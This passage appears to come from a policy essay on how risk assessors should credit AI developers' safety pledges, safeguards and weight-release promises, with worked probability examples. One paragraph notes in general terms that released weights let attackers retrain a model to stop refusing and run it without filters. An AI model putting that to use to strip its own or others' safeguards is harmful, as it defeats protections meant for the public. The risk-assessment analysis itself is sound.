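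A call for the whole industry to slow down, such as Dario Amodei's, is easy to make. It has no start date or speed limit, and it binds nobody. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every developer. In that paper's model, coordination lowers the risk from 75.0% to 4.1%. Even with a benefit that large, it would be better to forecast the slowdown as a separate scenario and estimate its chance directly than to give some credit for the mere possibility.

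A call for coordination may strengthen the case for regulation, because a company that would slow down only if its rivals did too may need a rule that binds them all.

### Developers who have promised nothing

A developer that hasn't made any promises may still run safeguards, and an assessor should count them if somebody has tested them. But there is less reason to expect safeguards to last without a written commitment, so the reduction in estimated risk should usually shrink faster in later years than it would with one.

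One unprotected model can also reduce the value of everyone else's safeguards, because people who want to cause harm can choose which model to use. Suppose four of five equally capable models have safeguards that stop 95% of attacks, and the fifth has none. The safeguards stop 76% of all attacks if attackers spread themselves evenly across the five models and give up when stopped, but they stop none if all the attackers switch to the fifth model.

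The right credit is somewhere between those extremes. It depends on how many attackers know about the fifth model and can use it, and on how capable it is. If the fifth model is a year behind the other four, their safeguards still give people a year to prepare before it catches up.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, retrain the model to stop refusing requests and run it without the developer's filters, and the developer can't ban them. These safeguards deserve almost no credit against determined attackers, whatever the developer has promised. They may still deserve some credit against casual misuse, because many people will use the model without changing it. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may be a longer-lasting safeguard, since an attacker would have to find the material and train the model on it, but testers would need to measure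 how much difference that makes.

A promise to keep the weights of dangerous models private is easier to credit while the developer keeps it, but the developer can't make the weights private again after publishing them. By contrast, a company that switches off a filter can switch it back on the next day. An assessor therefore needs to estimate the chance that the developer will ever publish the weights, not the share of the time that it keeps the promise. If that chance is 10% each year, there is a 41% chance that the weights are public within five years.
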